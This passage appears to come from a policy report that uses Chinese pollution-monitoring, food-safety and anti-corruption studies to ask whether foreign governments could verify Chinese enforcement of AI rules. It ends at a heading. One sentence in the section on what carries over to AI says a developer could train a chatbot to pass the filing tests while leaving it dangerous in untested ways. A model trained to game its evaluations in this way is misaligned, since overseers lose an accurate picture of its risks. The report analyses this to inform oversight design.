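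The productivity gap was also larger at automatic stations, where readings are harder to fake. Officials who could not alter the readings did more to clean the water, but only the water that flowed past the station. More reliable instruments therefore prevented false reports but increased the difference in cleanup between monitored and unmonitored water.

Companies may also move their activity to places with looser enforcement. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) reports that when regulators treated some stretches of the Yangtze more strictly than others, polluting activity shifted upstream, where it did more damage to people living downstream. An AI company that faced strict checks in one province could similarly rent computing power in another province or abroad.

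### American air on the sixth day

All of this also happens in states with independent courts. Under the US Clean Air Act, many stations measure particles only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses this schedule to compare satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

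The air around these stations contained 1.6 per cent fewer particles on monitored days. The difference was more than 7 per cent where a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero where its air had been good. It disappeared when a station closed, and did not appear around stations that measured every day. Zou also found that local governments were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. County and state governments have a motive to keep readings low, because a county that breaks the limit faces costly restrictions on its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

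The satellite passes over only once a day, at about 10.30 in the morning, so the difference between monitored and unmonitored days may be larger or smaller over a whole day. But it is small compared with the pollution that many Chinese cities left out of their reports. The air in Zou's study was cleaner on monitored days, so the Americans were not falsifying anything. Independent courts probably help to deter outright fraud, but they do not stop local governments from learning the monitoring schedule. The remedy for that is to measure every day or keep the dates secret.

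### Complaints that other people can see

Comparisons of this kind can detect cheating, but they cannot easily show what would reduce it. Researchers need randomized trials for that. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such trial in China, which covered 24,620 factories and power plants that together produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. Automatic monitors publish the plants' emissions every hour, so regulators already knew which ones were breaking the rules, yet more than a third had violated a standard in 2019.

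The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. From May to December 2020, they checked the published data every day for violations. If a plant in the public group broke a standard, a volunteer complained on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental bureau. If a plant in the private group broke one, a volunteer made a similar complaint through a hotline, a government website, a private message or a phone call to the company. Nobody complained about the control group. The volunteers responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

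Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60 per cent compared with the control group, and private complaints by about 25 per cent. In the public group, the concentration of sulphur dioxide in smoke fell by 12.2 per cent. The researchers then paid a marketing firm to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the Weibo posts. This raised the chance of a reply from the bureau by 40 per cent and the chance of an on-site investigation by nearly 65 per cent.

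Officials learned no new facts about pollution from the complaints, only that somebody minded and that other people could see whether the bureau responded. Regulators told Buntaine and colleagues that local politicians wanted them to protect growth and jobs, but that a protest could end a career. In the published version, the researchers write that public complaints seem to move regulators away from promoting growth and towards avoiding unrest. Large plants could also comply at short notice and at little cost, because almost all those the researchers visited had cleaning equipment but sometimes switched it off, as with the idle scrubbers.

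To test whether inspectors neglected the plants nobody complained about, the researchers put 95 per cent of plants in some cities into the complaint groups and only 70 per cent in others. Control plants did not pollute more where complaints were more common.

A second worry is that the data on violations came from the same kind of smokestack monitors that Karplus and colleagues distrusted. By 2020 the ministry had added monthly visits, cameras and algorithms that look for odd readings, and the researchers found no sign that complaints led plants to falsify their data. Sulphur dioxide in the surrounding air was also 3.5 per cent lower in the cities with more complaints, although the statistical evidence for that is weak. It is less certain that the effect would last, because officials might stop worrying about complaints after several years in which none turned into protests.

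### Grading city governments

Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) studied a different kind of outside pressure in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*. China's central government requires cities to publish information about polluters and how officials deal with them, but many cities had published very little. The Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Beijing environmental group, rates cities on how well they follow this rule. The researchers and the institute randomly chose which of a group of unrated cities would receive a public rating.

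The rated cities disclosed more after one year and kept up the improvement through a second year of ratings. The ratings did not noticeably increase media coverage or public interest in pollution, so the researchers think the ratings worked mainly by making it easier for the central government to see which cities were disobeying it.

The trial measured what cities published, not how much pollution their factories emitted, so a city could have earned a better grade without cleaner air. The result is still encouraging, because a private organisation influenced local governments without a court, an election or much publicity. It succeeded because it helped Beijing enforce a rule that Beijing already wanted cities to follow. A group that graded Chinese cities on how well they supervised AI laboratories might do as well if the leadership shared its aims, but the leadership could close the group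 down if it did not.

### Who chooses the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent teams to re-measure factories that the scheme's auditors had already checked. The teams found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit on particles, whereas the auditors had reported violations at only 7 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, much like the readings on China's blue-sky days. Auditors reported dishonestly even though an independent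 court had created the system.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. In about half of them, chosen at random, the regulator changed four things:

- It assigned auditors to factories at random.
- It paid them a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured some of the factories again to check the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

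Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, with the dirtiest ones cutting the most. Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so their character mattered less than who could reward or punish them.

Because auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally, a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring the same one again or withhold the fee from a strict one. These changes removed reasons to lie but gave auditors little reason to do careful work. The repeat measurements added one, because an auditor who invented a reading now ran a real risk that an engineer would find out. The regulator introduced most of these changes together and also paid more than the usual fee, so the trial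 cannot show how much each of them contributed.

### What inspectors know

The same four economists ran a second trial in Gujarat and found that official discretion can be useful (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspections at about half of 960 plants, chosen by lottery. Those plants complied only slightly more than before.

The regulator had been choosing its targets fairly well. When it decided which plants to inspect, half received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Its officials could draw on files, complaints and experience. Random visits took inspectors to many plants that were clean or only slightly over the limit, and the regulator seldom punished small violations. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much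 as the same number of random ones.

This estimate comes from a model in which the regulator sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. A regulator could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting its friends, and the number of inspections would not reveal it. Some random inspections are therefore valuable even if they find fewer violations, because no company can arrange to escape them.

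The two trials in Gujarat gave such different results because they concerned different decisions. Letting experienced officials decide where to look helped, while letting an auditor who depended on the factory decide what to write down did harm. A foreign government assessing Chinese enforcement should therefore worry most about discretion over what inspectors record and whether anyone acts on it, but it need not object to all discretion.

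### What carries over to AI

The findings on auditors transfer best to AI. If a developer chooses and pays the company that tests its models for dangerous abilities, that company has the same reason to please its client as an auditor in Gujarat. China's rules on ethics review already have this weakness, since developers may pick the outside centre that reviews their projects. Repeating a test may even be easier for AI than for smoke, which disperses, because a second team can run the same test on the same saved copy of a model. Random assignment of auditors is harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and developers would not want all of them to see their secrets. If the Chinese state took over the payments, auditors would depend on the state instead of the companies. That would be enough to give Beijing accurate reports if it wants them, but foreign governments would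 also need protection against reports that Beijing had edited.

Automatic reporting should also help, as long as the instrument records something relevant and nobody can tamper with it. It would be more useful for measuring a quantity, such as the number of chips in operation, than for judging whether a model is safe. Companies and officials would probably take most care over whatever the instrument covered, as at the river stations. A developer could train a chatbot to do well on the kind of question that China's filing tests use and leave it dangerous in ways the tests don't cover.

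False reports will be much harder to catch by looking for patterns. Other governments would have reason to be suspicious if dozens of companies reported training runs just under a limit on computing power, but China has only a few frontier developers, and each trains few models of that size. Ghanem and Zhang, by contrast, had up to ten years of daily readings from every city. Satellites can't supply the missing data on training runs.

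Public complaints depend on ordinary people being able to see the violation. They might work well for unlabelled videos or a chatbot that harms children, and the CAC already invites complaints of this kind. But if a laboratory trains a dangerous model and keeps it on its own servers, nobody outside will notice. If an employee posted about it, local officials might see the post as a leak of secrets rather than a sign of coming unrest.

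Rarity also changes what counts as success. Cutting violations by 60 per cent is an excellent result for smoke but may not be enough for forbidden training runs. It would also take many years to tell whether a policy had worked. Suppose Chinese developers committed one serious violation a year on average, at random times. About 37 per cent of years would pass without a violation. If a new policy cut the average by 60 per cent, that share would rise to about 67 per cent. A single year without violations would be only weak evidence that the policy was working, even if outsiders could be sure they had missed none.

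## Case histories from food safety

Foreign governments can test Chinese food at their borders, so food is one of the few areas in which they have regularly checked for themselves whether companies in China follow safety rules. Investigators and journalists have also described several serious failures inside China in detail. These accounts can show who knew about a violation, when they knew, and what they did about it, but not how often enforcement fails.

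### Watered milk

In the 2000s many Chinese dairy companies bought milk from independent collection stations, which bought it from small farmers. A supplier could earn more by adding water, but watered milk contains too little protein to pass a dairy's quality test. Some suppliers therefore added melamine, a cheap chemical used to make plastics. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) explains that the usual tests measure nitrogen, whether or not it comes from protein. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, so adding it made the protein content of watered milk appear normal.

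*The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* (Zhao and Lim, 2008) describes the pressures behind this fraud. Foreign brands dominated the market for expensive infant formula, so Chinese companies competed to sell cheaper formula. In 2008 the state planning agency also limited price rises for staple foods, and dairies passed the financial pressure on to farmers. Nobody supervised the collection stations, which the dairies did not own and, as the agriculture minister acknowledged, the state did not regulate.

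Sanlu, the leading Chinese formula producer, depended heavily on this kind of milk. The national quality inspection agency exempted companies with leading brands, including Sanlu, from its inspections. Tests later found up to 2,563 milligrams of melamine per kilogram in Sanlu's products, more than in any other company's. Inspectors might still have missed the melamine if they had used the same protein test as the dairies. But a government that exempted its most trusted AI developers from checks would make a similar mistake, because those developers would probably have the most powerful models.

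### Nine months of silence

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Sanlu begins to receive complaints about sick babies |
| June 2008 | Sanlu finds melamine in its formula |
| 2 August | Sanlu informs its board and the city government of Shijiazhuang |
| 5 September | Fonterra, which owns part of Sanlu, tells the New Zealand government |
| 8 September | New Zealand alerts Beijing, and a newspaper in Gansu reports 14 babies with kidney stones |
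| 9 September | The city informs the provincial government |
| 10 September | The province informs Beijing |
| 11 September | Sanlu admits the contamination and recalls its formula |

The city's leaders knew about the melamine for more than five weeks while babies went on drinking the formula. State Council investigators concluded that the leaders had broken the rules on reporting serious food incidents, according to China Daily's *Sanlu lied, hidding facts for months* (2008). Zhao and Lim attribute the silence mainly to local governments' dependence on large companies for jobs and revenue. The Beijing Olympics opened on 8 August, which gave officials another reason to avoid bad news.

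Central officials also missed a chance to act. On 30 June, a member of the public used the quality inspection agency's website to ask about Sanlu's milk powder. The agency replied that it would investigate only if it received more information, according to the South China Morning Post's *Complaints were received in June but nothing was done* (2008).

Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company, owned 43 per cent of Sanlu. It asked for a recall in August, but local officials blocked the recall, and Fonterra did not tell its own government until September. It is hard to say how much the warning from New Zealand achieved, because the Gansu newspaper published its report on the same day. Fonterra had access to the evidence but may have delayed raising the alarm because it had a large investment to protect. Foreign investors in a Chinese AI company would have the same reason to keep quiet.

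By December 2008 the health ministry had counted 294,000 sick children and six deaths. The true number was probably higher. Gossner and colleagues cite a screening of 2,085 children in which 17 per cent had stones, but only a quarter of those had symptoms. Inspectors also found melamine in formula from 21 other companies, out of 109 tested.

### What the courts did

Once Beijing took over, it acted quickly. Police arrested 18 suspects in less than three weeks. Courts eventually sentenced 21 people. Sanlu's chairwoman received life imprisonment, and two of the men were executed in November 2009. Shijiazhuang's mayor and Party secretary lost their posts, as did the head of the quality inspection agency. About a year later, the former agency head had a new job in the government's anti-pornography office.

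The sick children's parents had much less success in court. By late October 2008 they had submitted at least twelve lawsuits, but courts had accepted none, according to *Authorities Pressure Lawyers, Prevent Courts from Handling Milk Cases* (2008) by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China. A district court in Shijiazhuang cited instructions from a higher court and said it had to wait for the government's compensation plan. Officials in several places pressed lawyers not to take these cases, and at least 24 lawyers withdrew from a list of volunteers.

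Under the plan, Sanlu and the 21 other companies offered 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a milder one. In December, a Shijiazhuang court accepted a bankruptcy petition against Sanlu while courts were still turning parents away (Katz, *Class Action with Chinese Characteristics*, 2010). The Supreme People's Court opened the courts to these lawsuits in March 2009, a day after the government announced that it had finished paying compensation (JURIST, *China courts to hear tainted milk lawsuits*, 2009). By then about 95 per cent of the families had accepted the money, which supposedly prevented them from suing. Katz concludes that the government chose the timing to limit the courts' role.

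Hebei's most senior judge denied that the courts had refused the parents' lawsuits and said they had been waiting for the companies to pay (Shine's *Hebei set to accept melamine lawsuits*). But Chinese law did not require parents to wait for an offer before suing. By November 2009 courts had accepted only six civil suits, and the first hearing had ended without a verdict (JURIST's *China court hears first tainted milk civil lawsuit* (2009)). A year later a Beijing court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, who had organised the parents, to two and a half years in prison (Radio Free Asia's *Milk Dad Refused Compensation*).

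Some lawyers thought officials feared what a large lawsuit would reveal about their own dealings with dairy companies. The state could try milk traders and managers without publicly establishing what each official had known. A foreign government trying to learn why an AI rule had failed might likewise find that Chinese courts had punished the developer without explaining the regulator's role.

### New laws and dirty tankers

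China's legislature passed a Food Safety Law in February 2009 that abolished exemptions from inspection. A 2015 revision raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 30 times the value of the food and required formula producers to test every batch. The government also gave a single food and drug agency wider powers in 2013 and merged that agency into a general market regulator in 2018, according to *Impacts of Food Adulteration and Contamination*, a 2026 review. Other ministries remained responsible for farms and food standards. Since 2019, local Party leaders have shared responsibility for food safety with government leaders, under the rules listed in Ecolex's *Provisions on the Food Safety Responsibility System for the Local Communist Party* (2019).

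The crackdown did not deter everyone. Shanghai Panda Dairy, one of the 22 companies from 2008, was caught selling products with melamine again in 2009. In 2010 inspectors found dozens of tonnes of tainted milk powder in north-western China, some of it apparently left over from 2008. But no melamine poisoning on the scale of 2008 has come to light since. Infant formula suited close supervision because it had relatively few producers and inspectors now knew which chemical to look for.

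Regulators found it harder to anticipate new problems. Risk-based inspection concentrates on the most dangerous products and companies. *Carrying the black pot* (Wang, Demeritt and Rothstein, 2023) reports that China formally adopted it in 2002 but has applied it haltingly and unevenly.

In July 2024 the *Beijing News* reported that tankers were delivering fuel made from coal and then picking up cooking oil without anyone cleaning the tanks. Its reporters had followed them to two large suppliers: Hopefull, a private company, and a subsidiary of Sinograin, which manages the state's grain reserves. A driver told the reporters the practice was an open secret.

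Beijing again responded quickly to a problem it had failed to prevent. It announced an investigation within about a week and published penalties for companies and drivers in August. In March 2025 a policy document called for new standards for vehicles that carry food in bulk, according to Trivium China (2025). That September the legislature amended the Food Safety Law to require a licence for transporting certain liquid foods in bulk by road.

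The case still had much in common with 2008. China already had a standard that recommended separate tankers for cooking oil, but it was voluntary. The safety standard for the oil itself set no limit for the mineral oil that fuel leaves behind, so contaminated oil could pass its tests, just as milk with melamine had. Despite harsher punishments under the new laws, large companies still failed to check what they were responsible for, and inspectors did not discover a practice that drivers knew about.

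A 2025 case more closely resembles the silence in Shijiazhuang. A kindergarten in Tianshui, in Gansu province, used industrial pigments to colour its food, and more than 200 children had abnormal levels of lead in their blood. Local tests showed little wrong, but parents took their children to Xi'an, in the next province, where tests found far more lead. Gansu's investigators later reported that a Tianshui hospital had altered test results and that the provincial disease control centre had mishandled its own tests. As in the air-quality studies, measurements that local officials did not control showed that the local results were false.

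### Scale or incentives

Yasuda (2015), in *Why Food Safety Fails in China*, argues that the size of the country, its bureaucracy and its food industry is a more basic cause of these failures than corruption, obstruction by local officials or weak state capacity. In 2007 China had about 448,000 food processors, some 353,000 of them with fewer than ten employees, and around 200 million small farms.

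Yasuda's *On Feeding the Masses*, a book based on more than 200 interviews, explains why adding inspectors or rules does not solve this. Officials disagree about which level of government should regulate. A policy designed for one level, national or local, may not work at another and can create unexpected problems there. In Levitt's interview *China's top-down food safety system is failing*, Yasuda said that many officials and producers want safer food but struggle to develop an integrated solution. Campaigns do not provide one. The Paulson Institute's *How China Can Fix Its Food Safety System*, which presents Yasuda's proposals, says campaigns are relatively cheap but can leave companies unsure what the rules are.

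Zhao and Lim put more weight on political incentives. They think local officials will hide a problem as long as their careers and budgets depend on the company that caused it. Central leaders have strong reasons to want safe food. The Lowy Institute's *China's food safety crises* notes that Xi Jinping has warned that the Party's legitimacy could be at stake. But it also notes that senior leaders have their own supply of organic food, so they do not share the ordinary shopper's risk.

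The melamine case supports both explanations at different stages. Thousands of unsupervised collection stations were a problem of scale. But Sanlu was a single large company that told the city what was in its milk, and the city's leaders could have told Beijing without a better-organised bureaucracy.

Frontier AI has only a dozen or so developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of food companies, so scale should matter much less. The incentives that kept Shijiazhuang's leaders quiet would remain, and therefore seem more relevant to an AI rule than scale does.

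### Party inspectors and regulators' websites

If incentives matter most, pressure from the Party might achieve what reorganising agencies did not. *The Chinese Communist Party and regulatory transparency in China's food industry* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this using the websites of local food regulators in 298 prefectures, the level of government below the province, from 2008 to 2017. A website could earn four points, one each for naming companies that broke the rules, publishing test results, explaining food safety, and giving the public a way to report problems.

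Scores were 1.74 points higher after the Party's discipline inspectors visited a province, although the inspectors did not focus on food. Provincial food safety commissions, which the State Council created to improve food regulation, made no measurable difference.

The result for the inspectors is much weaker than it looks. All the inspections took place in 2013 and 2014, and Gao and colleagues left out the data from each province's inspection year. In the remaining data, every prefecture is uninspected until 2013 and inspected from 2014, so inspected and uninspected prefectures can't be compared in the same year. The average score across the country also rose by 1.73 points between 2008 and 2017, almost exactly the effect they attribute to the inspections, so they may have measured a national trend. The finding on the commissions is more reliable because provinces set them up in different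 years. Neither finding shows whether the food became safer.

### Ginger for export

China has a separate and stricter system for much of the food it sells abroad, partly because foreign governments rejected its products. In January 2002 the European Union suspended imports of most Chinese animal products after its inspectors found weak controls on veterinary drugs. The same year Japan found too much pesticide in frozen Chinese spinach. Chinese authorities began requiring vegetable exporters to use registered farms, where they could control pesticides and trace each batch. Chinese inspectors check food before it leaves the country, and the importing country may test it again at the border.

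In a 2007 white paper, the Chinese government reported that more than 99 per cent of exported food passed inspection. In domestic spot checks in 2006, only 77.9 per cent of food passed. Foreign results were consistent with the export figure. According to the white paper, 99.4 per cent of the Chinese shipments that Japan checked in 2006 passed, compared with 98.7 per cent of American ones. The domestic and export figures cover different foods and different tests, so the real gap in safety may be smaller. Border checks also cover only a sample of food, and officials in the United States at that time examined about 1 per cent of imports.

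An example from Shandong shows both systems in one place. In 2013 Chinese state television found farmers in Weifang treating ginger with aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide. The farmers knew how to grow ginger without it, and said they did so for export because foreign buyers tested for it.

Exporters could still evade the stricter system. In 2007 melamine in Chinese pet food ingredients made many American cats and dogs ill. One supplier had avoided the inspection required for food exports by labelling its shipments as non-food products. When American investigators reached the suspected factories, they found them closed and the machinery dismantled.

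The 2008 milk scandal also reached other countries. Gossner and colleagues report that 47 countries received products containing melamine, including sweets, biscuits and yogurt, but authorities outside China found almost no melamine in infant formula. Gossner and colleagues suggest that import bans may have kept contaminated formula out, or that many countries did not allow Chinese formula in the first place. Two Chinese producers of contaminated formula had exported to Bangladesh, Burundi, Gabon, Myanmar and Yemen, so babies abroad may have drunk it despite the absence of positive tests.

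### Did foreign checks help Chinese consumers?

Foreign checks seem to have helped people in China only a little. China banned melamine in animal feed in June 2007, after the pet food scandal. Regulators therefore knew more than a year before the Sanlu recall that melamine could make a product appear richer in protein, but they did not start testing milk for it. From about 2015 the government encouraged exporters to sell food of the same quality at home, made on the same production lines to the same standards. This probably helped some shoppers, but it would not have been necessary if export standards had already spread on their own.

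Yasuda offers a reason in proposals for the Paulson Institute. Separate systems simplify regulation, but they are difficult to extend to the rest of the country. An exporter can supervise a few hundred registered farms and pass the cost on to foreign customers, but nobody can supervise 200 million farms that way. Separate systems also reduce pressure for reform, since foreign buyers and senior officials already have safe food.

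Foreigners could most easily test the AI models that Chinese companies publish or sell abroad. The food record suggests that companies would take care over those models and might take less care over the ones that stay in China. That would be good enough for some rules. A French hospital that uses a Chinese model needs that model to be safe, whatever the developer sells in Chengdu. It would not be enough for a limit on dangerous training, because a model that never leaves a Chinese server could still help someone attack a foreign power grid. Foreign inspectors would have to check the training itself. If they could visit only registered data centres, a developer could follow the rule there and break it somewhere else, as the farmers in Weifang did with ginger.

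But the export system could work better for frontier AI than it did for food. China has so few frontier developers that a strict, separate system could cover all of them. The developers would also need a reason to cooperate. Food exporters risked losing a valuable market if they failed a test, and AI developers might accept similar checks in return for foreign customers or advanced chips.

### Cases nobody heard about

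Scandals give a distorted picture of enforcement because they include only the violations that were discovered. Melamine gave kidney stones to babies, who rarely have them, and doctors noticed. An additive that caused cancer 30 years later might have stayed in the milk. Reporters could investigate the tankers because they use public roads. Nobody knows how many other violations remained hidden, or how many poisonings inspectors prevented. Counting scandals would not be a reliable measure of enforcement, since a freer press would uncover more of them even if the food were no worse.

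Serious food scandals also occur in countries with independent courts. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America killed nine people. Managers had shipped some of the products despite tests showing contamination, and a court later sentenced the former chief executive to 28 years in prison. The Chinese cases therefore cannot prove that discretionary enforcement caused the failures.

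These cases are better evidence of how long officials can hide a violation. Shijiazhuang's leaders kept their secret for five weeks, by which time hospitals in several provinces were treating sick babies. But a forbidden AI training run might not hurt anyone until long after it had finished, so a city could hide one for much longer.

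## Studies of the anti-corruption campaign

Local leaders are less likely to hide a violation if they expect Beijing to find out and end their careers. Since Xi Jinping became Party leader in November 2012, the central leadership has punished officials for corruption on a scale China had not seen since Mao Zedong died in 1976. Researchers have studied whom the leadership punished, whom it spared and how officials responded to the campaign. Their work helps show how far the leadership will go to enforce a rule it cares about.

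### The Party judges first

The main investigator is a Party body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which has branches at every level of government. In 2018 the legislature added a National Supervisory Commission, which shares the Party commission's staff and also covers public employees who are not Party members.

Lorentzen and Lu (2018), in *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, describe three stages of a corruption case. Discipline inspectors first detain and question the official, who cannot see a lawyer or family members. After the Party reaches its verdict, prosecutors gather evidence for a criminal case, which a court then hears. They could not find any announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. Under the 2018 law, an official who objects to the detention can complain to the commission that ordered it, and then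 to the commission above that one, but not to a court.

Most anti-corruption cases never reach a court. Disciplinary bodies punished 983,000 people in 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*). In the first eleven months of that year, prosecutors charged about 26,000 people with crimes connected to their official duties (China Daily, 2026, *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025*), roughly 3 per cent of the number punished. Many of the others had broken Party rules without committing a crime, and received a warning or lost their posts.

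### A campaign that did not end

Earlier anti-corruption campaigns were brief. Xi's campaign began in much the same way, when he sent ten inspection teams to provinces and central organisations in May 2013. By October 2017, investigators had opened cases against almost 2.7 million officials, according to China Leadership Monitor. The new commission then gave the campaign a permanent legal basis, and the number of cases has stayed high.

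| | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People punished | 889,000 | 983,000 | 680,000 |
| Senior officials newly under investigation | 73 | 115 | 73 |

"Senior" here means provincial or ministerial rank and above. The 2026 figures come from the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (2026), which also reported punishing 105 senior officials in those nine months, some of them presumably investigated the year before. About 467,000 of the 680,000 people punished were people without official rank in villages, companies and similar organisations. Half of the actions the inspectors took were only criticism or a warning talk, and 4.1 per cent fell into the most serious category.

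The public learns the names of only some of the senior officials. *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (Yang, 2026) reports that the commission counted cases against 181 officials whose appointments the central Party controls. An earlier article by Yang (2026) had found only 65 such officials in the commission's disclosures for the year. Researchers who rely on published names may therefore miss many cases.

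### Corrupt officials or rivals?

Xi's supporters say the campaign targets corruption, while many critics see a purge of rivals. Lorentzen and Lu found evidence for both. They listed more than 1,000 officials whose investigations the Party announced between late 2012 and September 2015, and mapped who had been whose patron. Three men were at the centre of the network. The most powerful was Zhou Yongkang, the first member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, to face formal corruption charges. Bo Xilai, whom many regarded as Xi's main rival, ranked only 49th, because investigators had pursued few of his associates.

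The choice of targets was also related to corruption. Among the 23 cities in a 2012 World Bank survey of private companies, those where companies complained more about corruption tended to have more investigations later. City leaders promoted despite poor economic growth and without the usual career background were more likely to be investigated than other promoted leaders. Lorentzen and Lu's estimates imply a difference of about 8 percentage points, in a sample where 11 per cent of leaders came under investigation.

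In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) found a stronger role for rivalry in the years before Xi. They studied changes of provincial Party secretary between 1996 and 2012. When the old and new secretaries had powerful rival patrons in Beijing, prosecutors investigated 15 to 20 per cent more officials a year than usual. The newcomer gained control of the province by destroying the predecessor's network.

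These findings are compatible. If most officials in a province have taken bribes, a leader can choose targets for political reasons and still punish only guilty people. And a rise of 15 to 20 per cent means that rivalry does not explain most investigations. But an official deciding whether to obey a rule also cares about who escapes punishment, and Lorentzen and Lu's evidence on that is more troubling.

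### Ties that become public after a fall

One study covered 322 top provincial leaders in office in 2012. Of these, 41 had a possible tie to Xi: they came from the same province, had attended the same university or had worked in the same place at the same time. None of the 41 came under investigation by late 2015, compared with 27 of the other 281. If ties to Xi had made no difference, three or four of the 41 would probably have been investigated, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

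Some of the 41 with a possible tie to Xi may never have met him. Better information about ties exists only for officials who have fallen. Chinese journalists can expose minor officials but have to keep quiet about powerful ones until the Party acts. They then publish what they know about the fallen official's patrons and protégés. A researcher who used only these reports would conclude that knowing Zhou Yongkang always led to an official's downfall, because the reports leave out anyone who knew him and escaped punishment.

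Lorentzen and Lu dealt with this by jointly estimating how well a shared background predicts a real tie to one of the three central figures and how much such a tie raises the risk of investigation. A shared home province or workplace predicted real ties, but a shared university did not. Officials with real ties to the three men were more likely to be investigated. Possible ties to the other six members of the Standing Committee gave no clear protection, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

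Xi may simply have known more honest people than his colleagues did, though Lorentzen and Lu doubt this, given press reports about his family's wealth. If he was protecting officials with personal ties to him, that protection seems to last only as long as he wants it to. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua, two top generals who had served in Fujian, the province where Xi spent much of his early career.

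### Cheap land for the right families

Land sales offer a way to measure favours to companies. Local governments in China are the only sellers of long-term rights to use urban land, and they can reward a company by charging it less. *Busting the "Princelings"* (Chen and Kung, 2019) examined over a million sales from 2004 to 2016 and found that companies linked to relatives of Politburo members paid 55 to 60 per cent less than other buyers. Provincial Party secretaries who gave these discounts were 23.4 per cent more likely to be promoted to national office.

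Manso (2025), in *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, found that almost a third of the rows in the data were exact copies of others. The result on prices still held when Manso removed the copies. The table gives the discounts that the corrected estimates imply, based on plots within 500 metres of land that a connected company bought.

| When and where the sale took place | Discount for connected companies |
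|---|---|
| Up to 2012 | 60% |
| After 2012, no inspection or new Party secretary | 56% |
| After 2012, province inspected by a central team | 33% |
| After 2012, province inspected and Xi had replaced the Party secretary | None |

The discount disappeared only in provinces where Xi had both sent inspectors and appointed a new provincial secretary. A simpler comparison of inspections alone shows the discount falling from 56 to 14 per cent, but some of that fall was due to the new secretaries. The effect of inspections is also hard to separate from the general change in mood, because central teams had visited every province by the end of 2014. Manso found weaker evidence on the amount of land that connected companies bought. With the copied rows removed, these companies' advantage had already begun to shrink in 2011, before the campaign.

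### Fewer bribes in sight

Imports of conspicuous luxury goods fell after the campaign began. An official who stops wearing an expensive watch may have given up bribes, or may have asked to receive them later, for instance as a well-paid job after retirement. The number of investigations does not show which happened, for the same reasons that the CAC's counts do not show whether AI companies obey its rules.

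Land discounts are better evidence than watches because they measure what companies received in return for their bribes and connections. But measuring the discounts requires knowing which companies have connections. If a leader's relatives transferred their shares to a friend after 2012, the friend's company would count as an ordinary buyer, and the discount would seem to shrink even if the family still benefited.

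The way officials sell land is another clue. In an ordinary auction, bidders compete openly on one day. In a "listing", bids come in over about ten working days, and if only one bidder is active at the end, it gets the land. Officials can help a favoured company by delaying its competitors' applications. Manso (2026), in *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market*, found that the chance of a city using any listings fell by 7.8 percentage points over the five months around a corruption indictment there. Average land prices were 6.78 per cent higher in months with indictments. Open auctions can also be misleading. At some mass land auctions from 2021, more than 300 registered bidders represented only about 30 developers.

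Other estimates of the campaign's effect on land prices conflict. *The Economic Impact of China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Chen and Zhong, 2017) found that inspections raised prices by 3.9 per cent, while *Corruption, Land, and Housing* (Shi, Wang and Zhu, 2025) found that the campaign lowered them by 29.5 per cent of the average. Shi and colleagues used provincial data, in which a fall in demand for land could outweigh the end of some discounts. The price gap between connected and unconnected buyers of neighbouring plots measures favouritism more directly than the average price does.

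### Officials who stopped deciding

Punishing officials can also discourage honest work. In *Frightened Mandarins* (2022), Wang compared about 2,900 visits by provincial discipline inspectors with records of more than 545,000 plots that local land officials proposed for auction between 2012 and 2017. In the month after an inspection, officials in the inspected county proposed about 15 per cent less land. When Wang matched each county with others that had the same inspection history, the estimated fall was 25 to 40 per cent.

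Wang tested whether the officials had merely stopped proposing corrupt deals and concluded that this was unlikely. Officials said in interviews that they often had to bend rules to get anything done, for example by borrowing money from another project's budget. Inspectors, whose promotion could depend on how many cases they found, might treat this as a violation. Many officials drew the lesson expressed in a bureaucratic saying, "do no work, make no mistakes".

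The effect of such caution on AI rules depends on what happens when an official does nothing. A chatbot needs approval before its public launch, so a frightened official who puts off the decision delays the launch. In-house training needs no approval. If Beijing limited it but left local officials to look for violations, a frightened official might never look. Wang found similar declines in environmental regulation, which also depends on officials taking the initiative.

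### Punishing the powerful for fourteen years

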